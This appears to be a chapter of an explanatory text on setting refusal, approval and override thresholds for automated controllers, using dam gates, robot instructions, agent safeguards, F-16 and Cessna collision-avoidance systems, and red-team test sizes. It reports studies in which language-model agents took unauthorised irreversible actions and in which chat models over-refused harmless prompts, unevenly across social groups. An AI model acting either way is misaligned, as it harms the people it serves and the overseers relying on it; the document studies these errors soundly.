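### Why ten identical answers misled

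Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a limited way to measure its confidence, because the model can make the same mistake each time. In the six configurations, all ten labels agreed on 74% to 98% of the household instructions used for fitting, but the ten answers were not independent.

The method that uses only the labels has to decide how much doubt to leave after a unanimous vote. It does this by adding a small number v to the count for each of the four kinds:

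estimated probability of a kind = (votes for that kind + v) / (10 + 4v)

After ten votes for "clear", executing has an average loss of 28v/(10 + 4v) and asking has an average loss of 1. The robot therefore executes after unanimous "clear" votes only if the fitted value of v is below 10/24, or about 0.417.

For Gemma without reasoning, v was 0.447, so the robot asked about all of them. This was reasonable on the household test, where 38 of 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. With the new robots, all 42 such votes were right, so every question was unnecessary, and the average loss was 0.271, compared with 0.094 for the direct prompt. Claude Haiku without reasoning had the same problem. With either model, the method never executed a clear instruction in any test set.

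This was partly due to chance. Derner tried 81 values of v, and the next one down, 0.398, would have cut Gemma's loss on the new robots to 0.039. CATWAY avoids the problem because the ratings for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk still vary when the ten labels agree. With them, Gemma's loss on the new robots was 0.028.

### Limits of the CATWAY results

All the decisions were about text, and no robot, real or simulated, carried out a plan. Scripted users gave replies that were never partial or wrong. Derner based the losses on his own preferences, not on information from operators or accident records. CATWAY kept its advantage over the three direct uses of the models in most comparisons when he changed the table of losses, but this does not show which table is right for a particular factory.

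Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using only the household instructions set aside for fitting, but he defined the variants and the selection rule after seeing test results. Before seeing those results, he had planned to test the method that uses only the ten labels. That method beat the direct prompt and the unguarded agent in eight of ten comparisons with the new robots and did significantly worse in one. Because Derner designed the fix knowing about the failure, CATWAY's results on these sets are probably somewhat better than they would be on new ones.

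Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the infeasible household instructions and the instructions for the new robots. One of the tested models belongs to the same family. Derner checked the labels alone.

### Matching the safeguard to what can be undone

Asking a person is only one way to spend effort on a doubtful command. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a controller for software agents that chooses among several safeguards according to whether the action can be undone. It sorts actions into four classes:

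| Class | Example | Safeguards it adds to checking, asking and declining |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up a record | None |
| Reversible | Edit a file that has a backup | Trial run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system |
| Compensable | Place an order that the seller can refund | Human approval, and a trial run if the system offers one |
| Irreversible | Send money that cannot be recalled | Human approval |

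The examples are illustrative. For each available option, the controller multiplies the probability of error by the damage an error would do and by the share of errors that the safeguard would miss. It then adds the price of the safeguard and picks the lowest total. In the simulation of Zhang and colleagues, checking misses 42% of errors, a trial run 15% and human approval 4%. With prices of 0.020, 0.032 and 0.044, three actions that each have a 20% chance of error get different treatment:

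| Action | Damage if wrong | Execute directly | Check | Trial run | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 0.1 | **0.020** | 0.028 | – | – |
| Reversible | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.044** | – |
| Irreversible | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | **0.051** |

In simulated runs of 20 actions, 7.0% of CASEL's runs included a seriously harmful error. With the same amount of computing, the figure was 14.8% for a controller that applied its safeguards to the most uncertain actions, and 15.5% for a version of CASEL that could only check. A simpler controller, which ranked actions by probability times damage and gave the riskiest ones the strongest safeguard, did slightly better, at 5.8%. But it sent 12.6% of actions to a person for approval, compared with 8.7% for CASEL.

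Zhang and colleagues assumed the miss rates rather than measuring them. When they made every safeguard half as effective, CASEL's figure rose to 21.0%. The simulation supports the ranking of the methods under its assumptions but cannot predict how often a real agent would do harm.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran real language models from 1,036 saved points in simulated tool-use tasks. From each point they tried every available kind of next step, then let the model finish the task. The model went on to take an unauthorised irreversible action in 4.3% of runs after asking the user, 4.8% after looking something up, 3.4% after a reversible action and 3.7% after an irreversible one. These rates are not directly comparable, because irreversible steps were available at far fewer points, but they provide no evidence that asking first prevented such errors. Asking helps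 only as much as it improves the next decision, which the same model still made in these runs.

The designer of a dam controller has to judge whether a release is reversible by its consequences, because closing the gate does not bring back the water. The dam's owner can compensate people for flooded fields but not for a death. The controller can still run a limited trial by simulating the release in a computer model of the valley before it moves a gate.

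### Opening the gates part of the way

Suppose that near the crest, the controller can respond to an order for a full opening by opening the gates a quarter of the way. If the flood is real, this lowers the reservoir enough to reduce the loss from 480 to 120. If the order is harmful, most of the water stays within the riverbanks and the loss is 30 instead of 160. The formulas for asking apply with A_L = 120 and A_H = 30. The controller should open fully when p is below 0.48, refuse when it is above about 0.92, and open part of the way in between. At p = 0.75, the expected loss is 120 for either opening fully or refusing, and 52.5 for the partial opening.

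A half opening helps only if the losses are not proportional to the size of the release. If it did half the damage of a needless full release and left half the loss from a real flood, A_L/C_R + A_H/C_E would equal 1, and the half opening would never beat the better of the two full actions. It is useful when a small release does little harm or when a little extra capacity prevents most breaches.

Partial compliance is sometimes worse than both full compliance and refusal. A self-driving car told to cross a railway line, for example, is in more danger if it stops halfway across than if it crosses or waits. Designers therefore have to estimate the losses from partial compliance separately and cannot assume that they fall between the losses from complying and refusing.

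Partial opening also works well with asking. The controller can open the gates a quarter of the way, phone the engineer, and open them fully or close them when the answer comes. This reduces the harm from delay, which made asking too risky near the crest.

### A second approver

The person who sent a command is often the wrong person to ask about it. A forger will confirm a forged order, and an operator who has confused two dams will probably confirm the mistake. Suppose the sender confirms 98% of legitimate commands and 90% of harmful ones. Early in the night, if a command has p = 0.30, p falls to 0.28 if the sender confirms it and rises to 0.68 if not. The controller refuses either way, so asking the sender can't change the decision. Asking the duty engineer would lower p to 0.04 with a confirmation or raise it to 0.89 without one.

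Like any backup, a second approver needs separate information, such as a view of the river, and a separate telephone line.

Asking too often can remove most of the benefit of asking. With the engineers' 100 commands and the early costs, the controller should refuse the ten commands scored 0.80 and phone an engineer about the other 90. The total cost is then 608, compared with 1,400 without asking. But an engineer who gets so many calls, most of them about legitimate commands, may start to approve commands without looking. If the engineer approves 50% of the harmful commands instead of 10%, the total rises to 1,376, almost as much as without asking.

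At a base rate of 1% this problem is smaller, because most commands would have a p below the lower threshold and need no call. The designer should still count the approver's attention as part of the burden of each question. A larger burden raises the lower threshold, which removes the least useful calls first.

### Overrides

An override lets the sender force through a command the controller has refused, which changes both costs. Suppose that near the crest, operators override three-quarters of wrongful refusals in time to prevent the loss, while forgers and mistaken operators override a quarter of correct refusals.

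- Refusing a legitimate command now costs 480 only a quarter of the time, so C_R falls to 120.
- Refusing a harmful command now leads to a loss of 160 a quarter of the time, or 40 on average. Executing it costs only 120 more than that, so C_E falls to 120.

The threshold falls from 0.75 to 120/240 = 0.5. At p = 0.6, the controller would previously have executed the command, at an average cost of 96. It should now refuse first, at an average cost of 72. A refusal that the operator can override works like a question with a default answer of "no".

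If forgers override as often as operators do, both costs fall by three-quarters and the threshold stays at 0.75. But refusals become much less effective. At p = 0.8, refusing costs 120 on average, compared with 96 if there were no override.

The rule of Slavkovik and colleagues against overriding a refusal that protects bystanders is part of a longer list:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
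|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including bystanders | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The act is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Another task is more urgent or efficient | In an emergency |

This is easy to apply, but it treats alike two commands at the dam that need different rules. Opening the spillway fully and closing all the gates can both endanger people downstream. For a full opening near the crest, the override lowers the average cost of refusing at p = 0.8 from 96 to 56. For an order to close the gates, where C_R is 5 and C_E is 495, the same override raises the average cost of refusing at p = 0.5 from 2.5 to 62.5. In general an override is worth allowing when

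(share of wrongful refusals overridden) · (1 − p) · C_R > (share of correct refusals overridden) · p · C_E

where C_R and C_E are the costs without an override. A designer who cannot estimate the two shares may reasonably prefer the fixed table, particularly since Slavkovik and colleagues warn that operators may use an override to protect themselves at the expense of others.

The design of the override affects how often people override wrongful refusals and how often they override correct ones. Slavkovik and colleagues require the machine to give its reasons for refusing, and the user to show authority before overriding the refusal. If a dam controller reports that its gauge reads well below the crest, an operator who has seen a flood upstream can tell that the refusal didn't account for it. If the controller also names the dam, an operator who meant a different one can withdraw the order.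 Giving reasons can therefore increase justified overrides and reduce mistaken ones. Requiring a second person to approve the override would stop more people with forged authority, but it would also delay operators in a real flood.

Slavkovik and colleagues also call for careful tracking of security risks and of who has taken on liability. A record of each override, with the controller's reasons and the state of the reservoir, lets the owner find out later which refusals were wrong and how often people overrode correct ones. An override does not prove that the refusal was wrong. Staff who can override a single refusal this way also have less reason to disable the controller.

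## Capping one error instead of pricing both

Some designers will not measure the harm of both errors on one scale. They may distrust any number put on a life, or a regulator may have already decided how often a controller may execute a harmful command. They can instead set a maximum rate for the worse error and then make the other error as rare as that limit allows. At the dam, they might limit the controller to executing at most 1% of harmful commands and have it refuse as few legitimate ones as possible within that limit.

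### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper solved this problem for a designer who knows how probable each piece of evidence is under a harmful command and under a legitimate one. Write α for the cap on the wrongful-compliance rate. The controller should

- refuse when the likelihood ratio is above some number k,
- execute when it is below k, and
- refuse with a fixed probability when it equals k.

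The designer chooses k and that probability to make the wrongful-compliance rate exactly α. According to the lemma, no other rule that uses the same evidence and keeps that rate at or below α has a lower wrongful-refusal rate.

Among the engineers' 100 commands, each harmful command stopped comes with one wrongful refusal in the group scored 0.50 and four in the group scored 0.20. A controller that must stop a certain share of harmful commands should therefore first refuse the commands with the highest likelihood ratios.

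With a cap of 25%, the controller refuses the top two groups and a random half of the 0.20 group. It executes five of the 20 harmful commands and refuses 15 of the 80 legitimate ones, a wrongful-refusal rate of 18.75%. An owner who doesn't want to refuse commands at random has to refuse the whole 0.20 group, which raises that rate to 28.75%.

The lemma can be applied without knowing the costs or the base rate. Since p rises with the likelihood ratio, the result is still a refusal threshold on p, only chosen differently. But the lemma does require the two sets of probabilities, which a designer rarely knows. If the controller's scores rank commands badly, wrongful compliance can still stay under the cap, but the wrongful-refusal rate will be higher than it needs to be given the evidence.

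### Setting the threshold from examples

Suppose the engineers have 1,000 examples of harmful commands and want to execute at most 1% of such commands in future. If they simply lower the threshold until only ten of the 1,000 pass, the true rate will be above 1% about half the time, because the 1,000 examples are only a sample.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated the failure by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and set a threshold on each dataset so that the observed error rate just met a 5% cap. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

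Their remedy uses order statistics, which are simply the scores sorted by size. For a gate controller the steps are:

1. Set aside n harmful commands that nobody used to build the scores.
2. Score them and sort them from least to most suspicious.
3. Choose δ, the acceptable chance that the true wrongful-compliance rate exceeds the cap.
4. Find the largest number s for which the following sum is no more than δ:

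   Σ (from i = 0 to s) of C(n, i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

5. Let the s least suspicious examples pass, and refuse any command that scores at least as high as the next one.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. The sum is the probability that s or fewer of the n examples would pass if the true rate were exactly α. When it is small, so few passes would be surprising unless the true rate was below the cap. For 1,000 examples and a cap of 1%, the sum gives:

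| Harmful examples that pass | Chance that the true rate is above 1% |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 6.6% |
| 9 | 46% |
| 10 | 58% |

To be 95% sure of meeting the cap, the engineers can let at most four of the 1,000 examples through, an observed rate of 0.4%. More data narrows the gap between the allowed observed rate and the cap. With 10,000 examples, they could let 83 through, or 0.83%.

The procedure also needs a minimum number of examples. Even if none pass, the chance of exceeding the cap is (1 − α)ⁿ, so n must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α). For a cap of 1% and 95% confidence, the engineers need 299 examples. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure with looser defaults, a cap of 10% and a 10% chance of exceeding it, for which 22 examples are enough.

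The engineers at the dam have only 20 harmful commands, so the lowest cap they could meet with 95% confidence is about 14%, and only if none of the 20 pass. Three of the 20 are in the lowest-scoring group, so the controller would have to refuse all 100 commands to meet that cap.

Tong and colleagues faced the same shortage in data on mass killings by governments. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations preceded a killing, and they had to set aside half of those 60. Their best method kept false alarms below 40% of peaceful cases only when they allowed it to miss up to 20% of mass killings. More examples of peaceful years could improve the scores and reduce false alarms, but lowering the cap on missed killings requires more examples of killings.

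The guarantee also holds only if the examples and future harmful commands are all drawn independently from the same source. Operators' typing errors are poor evidence of what a forger would send, and a forger who learns which commands get through can send more of them.

### Bounding an average instead

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee from fewer examples. If s of n harmful examples pass, the designer requires

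(s + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra one in the numerator counts the next harmful command as if it will pass. With 1,000 examples and a cap of 1%, the threshold can let nine through instead of four, and 99 examples are enough to set one. This rule is the yes-or-no case of a formula that *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) states for any loss with a known maximum.

Both methods can be right because they give different guarantees. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the conformal bound holds on average over both the collected examples and the next case. If many engineers each collected their own examples and set their own threshold, their average wrongful-compliance rate would be at most 1%, but any one of them could have a higher rate. With nine passes in 1,000, the chance that a particular threshold's true rate exceeds 1% is 46%. With no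 passes in 99, that chance is 37%, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 3% is one in 20.

A company that calibrates separate controllers for hundreds of dams might reasonably accept a bound on their average error rate. The people living below one dam depend on a single threshold for years, so the order-statistic method suits them better.

**The guarantee requires that tightening the threshold never increase the loss.** Wrongful compliance meets this condition, because a controller that refuses more commands can't execute more harmful ones. Total damage doesn't meet it, because refusing more commands makes needless floods rarer but breaches more likely. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the guarantee can fail by almost any amount when the condition isn't met.

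One repair is to replace the loss at each threshold with the greatest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. At the dam, this greatest loss could never be less than the damage from refusing everything, so no threshold could meet a cap below that damage. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead shows that the proof needs only a stable threshold, one that a single additional example would barely change, and that a steadily falling loss is one way to get stability.

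### The price hidden in a cap

A threshold set by a cap implies a cost ratio, as any threshold does. The likelihood ratio at that threshold is k, so the formula for pricing both errors gives:

**C_E / C_R = (1 − b) / (b · k)**

where b is the base rate. To see its size, take the pair of bell curves that Tong and colleagues used in their simulation and read them as suspicion scores. Legitimate commands average 0 and harmful ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The area under the ROC curve is 0.92, which is better than the dam's old evidence.

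To execute only 1% of harmful commands, the controller must refuse every command scoring above −0.33, which includes 63% of legitimate commands. At that threshold, k is 0.07, so the controller refuses even when the evidence is 14 times as probable under a legitimate command as under a harmful one. If 1% of commands are harmful, the implied cost ratio is 99 × 14.2, or about 1,400. The dam's safety board had settled on a ratio of 4 for the early part of the night.

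If the board is right that C_R is 40 and C_E is 160, 10,000 commands cost about 249,000 under the cap and 13,500 under the priced threshold. But under the priced threshold the system would execute 73% of the harmful commands, because they are so rare that stopping more of them would block too many legitimate ones. A regulator could find that figure unacceptable even though the total cost is lower. The board and the regulator would then disagree about the costs, and they could at least argue about whether a needless flood is four times or 1,400 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

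The implied price also changes with the quality of the evidence, even when the stakes do not. Moving the two bell curves closer together or further apart, with the same cap of 1% and the same base rate, gives:

| Area under the ROC curve | Legitimate commands refused | Implied C_E / C_R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 91% | 615 |
| 0.92 | 63% | 1,405 |
| 0.98 | 25% | 1,181 |
| 0.998 | 5% | 365 |

**With weak evidence, a strict cap makes the controller refuse nearly everything.** In the first row, it obeys fewer than one legitimate command in ten. With no evidence, it could meet the cap only by refusing 99% of commands at random. A designer who used expected costs would instead choose the single action with the lower average cost, which near the crest would usually be opening the gates.

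### A system that overrides the pilot

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter capped the opposite error. The system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes this as a step beyond systems that only warn the pilot. The pilot's input is the command, which is harmful if following it would end in a crash, and an unnecessary takeover is a wrongful refusal.

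The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Light aircraft climb too weakly to rely on that manoeuvre alone, so a version for them also considers climbing turns to the left and right. It acts only when two of the three escape routes are unsafe and the third is about to become unsafe.

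Waiting that long makes wrongful refusals rare. Several seconds before impact, many pilots flying towards a hill are about to turn away, but at the last moment almost nobody still flying towards it is doing so on purpose. The F-16 can wait longer than a light aircraft because it can pull up harder.

### Why non-interference comes before preventing a crash

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version, ranks three requirements:

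1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

The first means the system must not make flying more dangerous. For example, it switches itself off if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because pulling up while inverted would fly the aircraft into the ground. The second means it must stay inactive unless a collision is imminent. The third applies only when the first two allow it, so the system does nothing in uncertain cases, even though the pilot may be about to die.

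That order makes sense given how pilots treated earlier systems. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore ground-collision warnings or turned the systems off because so many warnings were false. After a decade of work on the technology, flying a working aircraft into the ground was still the US Air Force's leading cause of aircraft losses. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, later found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on the absence of nuisance activations.

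In an invented example, 100 flights are heading for a crash. A sensitive system would save 98 if it were on, but pilots have switched it off in half of them, so it saves 49. A more restrained system would save only 80, but pilots leave it on in 98% of flights, so it saves about 78. Non-interference therefore ranks higher because it saves more pilots, which doesn't require valuing an undisturbed flight above a life. Once pilots leave the system on, this argument no longer applies, and giving up protection to remove the last few nuisances would cause more deaths.

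The F-16's record supports the design. According to the undated FAA VAIL Project guide, no F-16 had flown into the ground in this way in more than eight years with the system installed. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 fighter pilots, but its source for that count dates from 2021, so the total is probably higher now. A count of saves doesn't give either error rate, because it omits needless activations and the number of crashes the system had a chance to prevent.

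### Results for light aircraft

In the same report, for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Hook and colleagues measured both errors for a NASA system adapted to the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. To test how well it prevented crashes, they simulated 64,493 flights over southern California in which an autopilot held a set course, often towards the ground. The system took over in 49,804 of them and the aircraft cleared the terrain in 98.45%. Failures were more common in mountains and at low speed. Left climbing turns succeeded 96.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for right turns, probably because the system predicted left turns less accurately.

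In the 771 failures, the system overrode the harmful input, but too late or without enough climbing power. These failures therefore reflect the quality of the recovery more than the decision to refuse. One simulated flight crashed without the system activating, and the researchers excluded it because the aircraft had started too close to the ground.

To test for nuisance activations, they ran the system on recorded tracks of Cessna 172 flights from January to April 2021, none of which had ended in a collision. The system would have activated at least once in 34.05% of the 8,241 flight segments, which totalled 3,377 hours. It would have activated 6,757 times in all, or about twice per flight hour.

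Most activations happened near runways, where aircraft fly low on purpose. The system already ignores threats within a rectangle around each known runway. In the March data, this raised the share of segments without an activation from 40% to 66%. Many of the remaining activations were just outside the rectangle, often while pilots practised landing and taking off again. Some were arguably justified, such as those during emergency-landing practice away from a runway, and a few came from errors in the recorded altitude. The 34% of segments that still had an activation therefore somewhat overstates the nuisance rate, but correcting for such cases is unlikely to make it small.

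Hook and colleagues conclude that this version favours protection over avoiding nuisance, and suggest giving up some protection to reduce nuisance. It fails the second of the ranked requirements, and its 98% success rate cannot make up for that. A takeover close to the runway could also endanger the aircraft, which would breach the first requirement.

An earlier version performed better in test flights. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few nuisance activations in 53 of them. Those flights totaled only 61.3 hours and had test crews, whereas the recorded tracks include many training flights of the kind that caused the most activations.

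### Turning the ranking into caps

LeClair and colleagues wrote their report to show how the FAA could certify such a system, which required numbers. They adapted most of them from the rules for TCAS, the airborne collision-warning system:

| Requirement | Event | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | An erroneous activation creates a risk of collision | 1 in 10,000 flight hours near airports, 1 in 100,000 en route |
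| Do not interfere | The system activates needlessly | Goal of 1 in 1,000 flight hours en route over mountains, at most 1 in 10 in continuous low flight there |
| Prevent collisions | The system fails to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |

LeClair and colleagues accept that every safety system has some chance of causing harm, so putting "do no harm" strictly first would mean leaving the system out of the aircraft. A cap makes the requirement achievable by setting a tolerable level of harm. Once the system is within that level, the next requirement counts.

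How strict a cap is depends on its denominator. If the last limit were counted per flight hour, a system could cause or allow a crash every 1,000 hours. That is about 100 times the rate of fatal accidents in US general aviation (mostly small private aircraft), which was 0.98 per 100,000 flight hours in 2019. The limit makes sense only as a share of the occasions when the system is needed, which is how LeClair and colleagues justify it. By that measure, the 1.55% failure rate in the Cessna simulations is about 15 times too high, although the simulated flights were harsher than ordinary flying.

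They also propose a check, the risk ratio, that comes close to weighing both errors. It divides the collisions expected with the system by those expected without it. If 100 aircraft would otherwise crash, and the system cannot help 15 of them, fails to save two and causes one new crash, the ratio is 18/100 = 0.18. Any ratio below 1 means fewer crashes overall. The calculation gives a crash the system causes the same weight as one it fails to prevent, so one new death is acceptable in exchange for more than one life saved, which a strict rule of "do no harm" would forbid.

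### Where each method breaks down

Strict ranking is easy to explain and doesn't require estimating how bad each error is, but it lets a trivial difference in a higher requirement outweigh any difference in a lower one. Suppose two collision-avoidance systems are equally unlikely to cause harm. One interferes 1.00 times per 1,000 hours and prevents half of all crashes, while the other interferes 1.01 times and prevents 98%. A designer using strict ranking would choose the first. In practice, two designs almost never tie on the higher requirement, so the lower one almost never affects the choice. Ranking works best for settling clear conflicts, such as what to do when a sensor has failed.

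With a cap on interference of 2 per 1,000 hours, both systems would qualify and the designer would choose the second. But a cap does not adjust when the stakes change. Suppose the dam's owner allows a wrongful-refusal rate of at most 5% at every water level and requires the same decision for all commands in a group. The controller can then refuse only the most suspicious group. Near the crest, this policy also has the lowest expected harm, but early in the night, refusing the top two groups would cause less.

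A cap on the error rate also does not limit the number of errors. If the controller executes 1% of forged commands, a forger who sends 100 independent ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A controller that weighed the harm of both errors and kept updating its estimate of how often commands are forged would require stronger evidence as the forgeries arrived, whereas one with a fixed cap would keep the same threshold.

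Assigning a cost to each error avoids these problems only if the costs and the estimates of p are roughly right. A cap set by the order-statistic method keeps its guarantee however poor the scores are, as long as new harmful commands resemble the examples.

A designer with some confidence in the costs of both errors can use them to set the threshold, then add a cap on one error as a backstop. If the cap rarely changes the decision, it protects against a mistake in the costs with little downside. If it often does, the designer should compute the cost ratio it implies at each water level. If the cap treats a needless flood as 1,400 times as bad as a wrongful refusal when the dam is about to overtop, the designer needs to loosen the cap or get a better gauge.

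## Measuring both error rates

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, counts both kinds of error equally, so it is as misleading for a gate controller as for a drunk-driving detector. Suppose dams near the crest receive 10,000 orders to close all the gates, 1% of them harmful, and the loss is 5 for each legitimate order refused (C_R) and 495 for each harmful order executed (C_E). A controller that executes every order is 99% accurate, and its total loss is 100 × 495 = 49,500. A controller that refuses 8.75% of the legitimate orders and executes 35% of the harmful ones is 91% accurate, but its total loss is about 21,700.

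### One rate does not predict the other

It would be convenient if a low wrongful-compliance rate implied something about wrongful refusals, since a designer could then measure one and infer the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested this on 21 language models with publicly available weights. They sent each model harmless and harmful prompts and had two other models judge the answers. The share of harmless prompts that a model refused was almost uncorrelated with the share of harmful prompts that it answered harmfully (r = −0.03, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 no linear relation). Four of the models show the range, on a prompt collection called OR-Bench:

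| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The near-zero correlation depends heavily on including Airavata-7B. Across the 22 models in the paper's appendix, the correlation between the two OR-Bench rates is about −0.02, but it is about −0.38 without Airavata-7B. Even then, one rate accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other.

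This result is compatible with the trade-off along an ROC curve, because each curve describes a single controller. Different models have different curves, so one can have lower rates of both errors than another. The audit covered chat models, which do harm through text, so it cannot show how the two rates are related among machine controllers. It does show that a designer should measure the relation rather than assume it.

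### Rates by type of command and severity

A single pair of error rates can still hide differences between types of request. On a set of prompts about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Similarly, a dam controller might rarely refuse routine adjustments but often refuse requests to open the gates fully during a flood.

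The severity of an error matters as much as its type. Suppose engineers test two controllers on 1,000 harmful commands. Of these, 900 would flood fields at a cost of 20 each, and 100 would flood houses at a cost of 1,420 each, so the average C_E is 160.

| | Field floods executed | House floods executed | Wrongful-compliance rate | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 44 | 1 | 4.5% | 2,300 |
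| Controller B | 10 | 15 | 2.5% | 21,500 |

Controller B has the lower error rate but does nine times as much damage. The engineers should report each severity class separately, or at least weight each error by the damage it does.

### Expected loss per command

An owner who must choose between two controllers eventually needs one number. With b for the base rate, r for the wrongful-refusal rate and m for the wrongful-compliance rate, it is

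**expected loss per command = (1 − b) · r · C_R + b · m · C_E**

Suppose a cautious gate controller happens to have Llama-3-8B's two rates and a permissive one has DeepSeek-R1-7B's. With the early-night costs, C_R = 40 and C_E = 160, they compare as follows:

| Policy | Loss per command at b = 1% | Loss per command at b = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious controller | 4.41 | 3.65 |
| Permissive controller | 0.58 | 9.59 |
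| Execute everything | 1.60 | 32.00 |
| Refuse everything | 39.60 | 32.00 |

The permissive controller is better when 1% of commands are harmful, and the cautious one is better when 20% are. They perform equally well at a base rate of about 8.5%. Changing the costs can also change which controller is better. Near the crest, where C_R is 480, the permissive controller is better until about 53% of commands are harmful.

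The last two rows are worth including in any such comparison. At a base rate of 1%, the cautious controller stops 99.7% of harmful commands but does worse than no controller because it blocks so many legitimate ones. A controller with Qwen-2.5-7B's rates would lose only about 0.3 per command at either base rate.

This comparison holds each controller's error rates fixed. If the engineers can adjust the thresholds, they should compare the controllers at the best threshold for each base rate. They should also publish both error rates, the base rate and the costs alongside the expected loss, so that the owner of a different dam can recalculate the loss.

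The mix of commands can change this average even if the controller's behavior does not change. When Derner moved from household instructions to instructions for new robots, the different mix alone raised the direct prompt's average loss by 0.13 to 0.28 per instruction, depending on the model. The new set had a larger share of ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe instructions, on which the direct prompt erred most.

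### How many tests are enough

A controller that executes none of the harmful commands in a test may still execute some later. If its true wrongful-compliance rate is q, the chance that it passes n independent tests without an error is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) when q is small. That chance falls to 5% when nq = ln 20, or about 3. So after zero failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is

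**q ≈ 3 / n**

Doctors use the same rule for complications that have not yet happened. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons when n is above 30. The exact bounds are:

| Harmful commands tested, none executed | 95% upper bound on the wrongful-compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 142 | 2.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
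| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The second row shows CATWAY's result on 142 unsafe instructions, none of which it executed. A controller that executes unsafe instructions at a true rate of 1% would get the same result about 24% of the time. If CATWAY had executed one of the 142, the upper bound on its true rate would be about 3.3%.

To claim a wrongful-compliance rate below one in 10,000, an engineer needs to test about 30,000 harmful commands without a failure. The bound applies separately to each group of commands, so claiming a rate below 1% for each of four types takes about 300 tests per type, or 1,200 in total. The same bound applies to wrongful refusals, so a controller that obeys all 60 legitimate emergency commands in a test could still have a wrongful-refusal rate of almost 5% in emergencies.

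The amount of evidence the owner should demand depends on how much harm each error would do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats the decision to release a system as another choice between two errors: releasing an unsafe system and needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Suppose the first does 100 times as much harm, and the system is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. The tests must then raise the odds that it is acceptable to 100 to 1. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "acceptable" means half that, this takes 915 tests without a failure. If "unsafe" means a rate of one in 10,000, and "acceptable" is again half that, it takes about 92,000.

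**An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate.** Suppose the old controller is known to execute 1% of harmful commands, and a new one has executed none of 142. Comparing 1% with the new controller's 95% upper bound of 2.1% favours the old one. But if the owner considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test, the average rate after it is 1/144, or about 0.7%, which favours the new one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% bounds in decision calculations can backfire.

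*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds makes the problem worse. With 30 clean tests on each of five command types, the upper bound on each type's error rate is about 9.5%. If all five rates were that high, the chance of 150 clean tests would be about three in ten million. The bound on their average is only about 2%.

### Why near-duplicate tests count for less

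The 3/n rule requires independent tests. Suppose engineers write 1,000 emergency and forgery scenarios and word each one 30 ways to reach 30,000 commands. If the controller handles one wording correctly, it will probably handle the other 29 correctly, so they add little information.

The usual correction divides the number of tests by the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) · ρ

where k is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same scenario. With k = 30 and ρ = 0.9, the design effect is 27.1, and the 30,000 commands are worth about 1,100 independent ones. The upper bound after no failures is then about 0.27%, not 0.01%. Kaur notes that this correction is only approximate and recommends a statistical model of the clusters where they matter. A cautious alternative is to count each scenario once.

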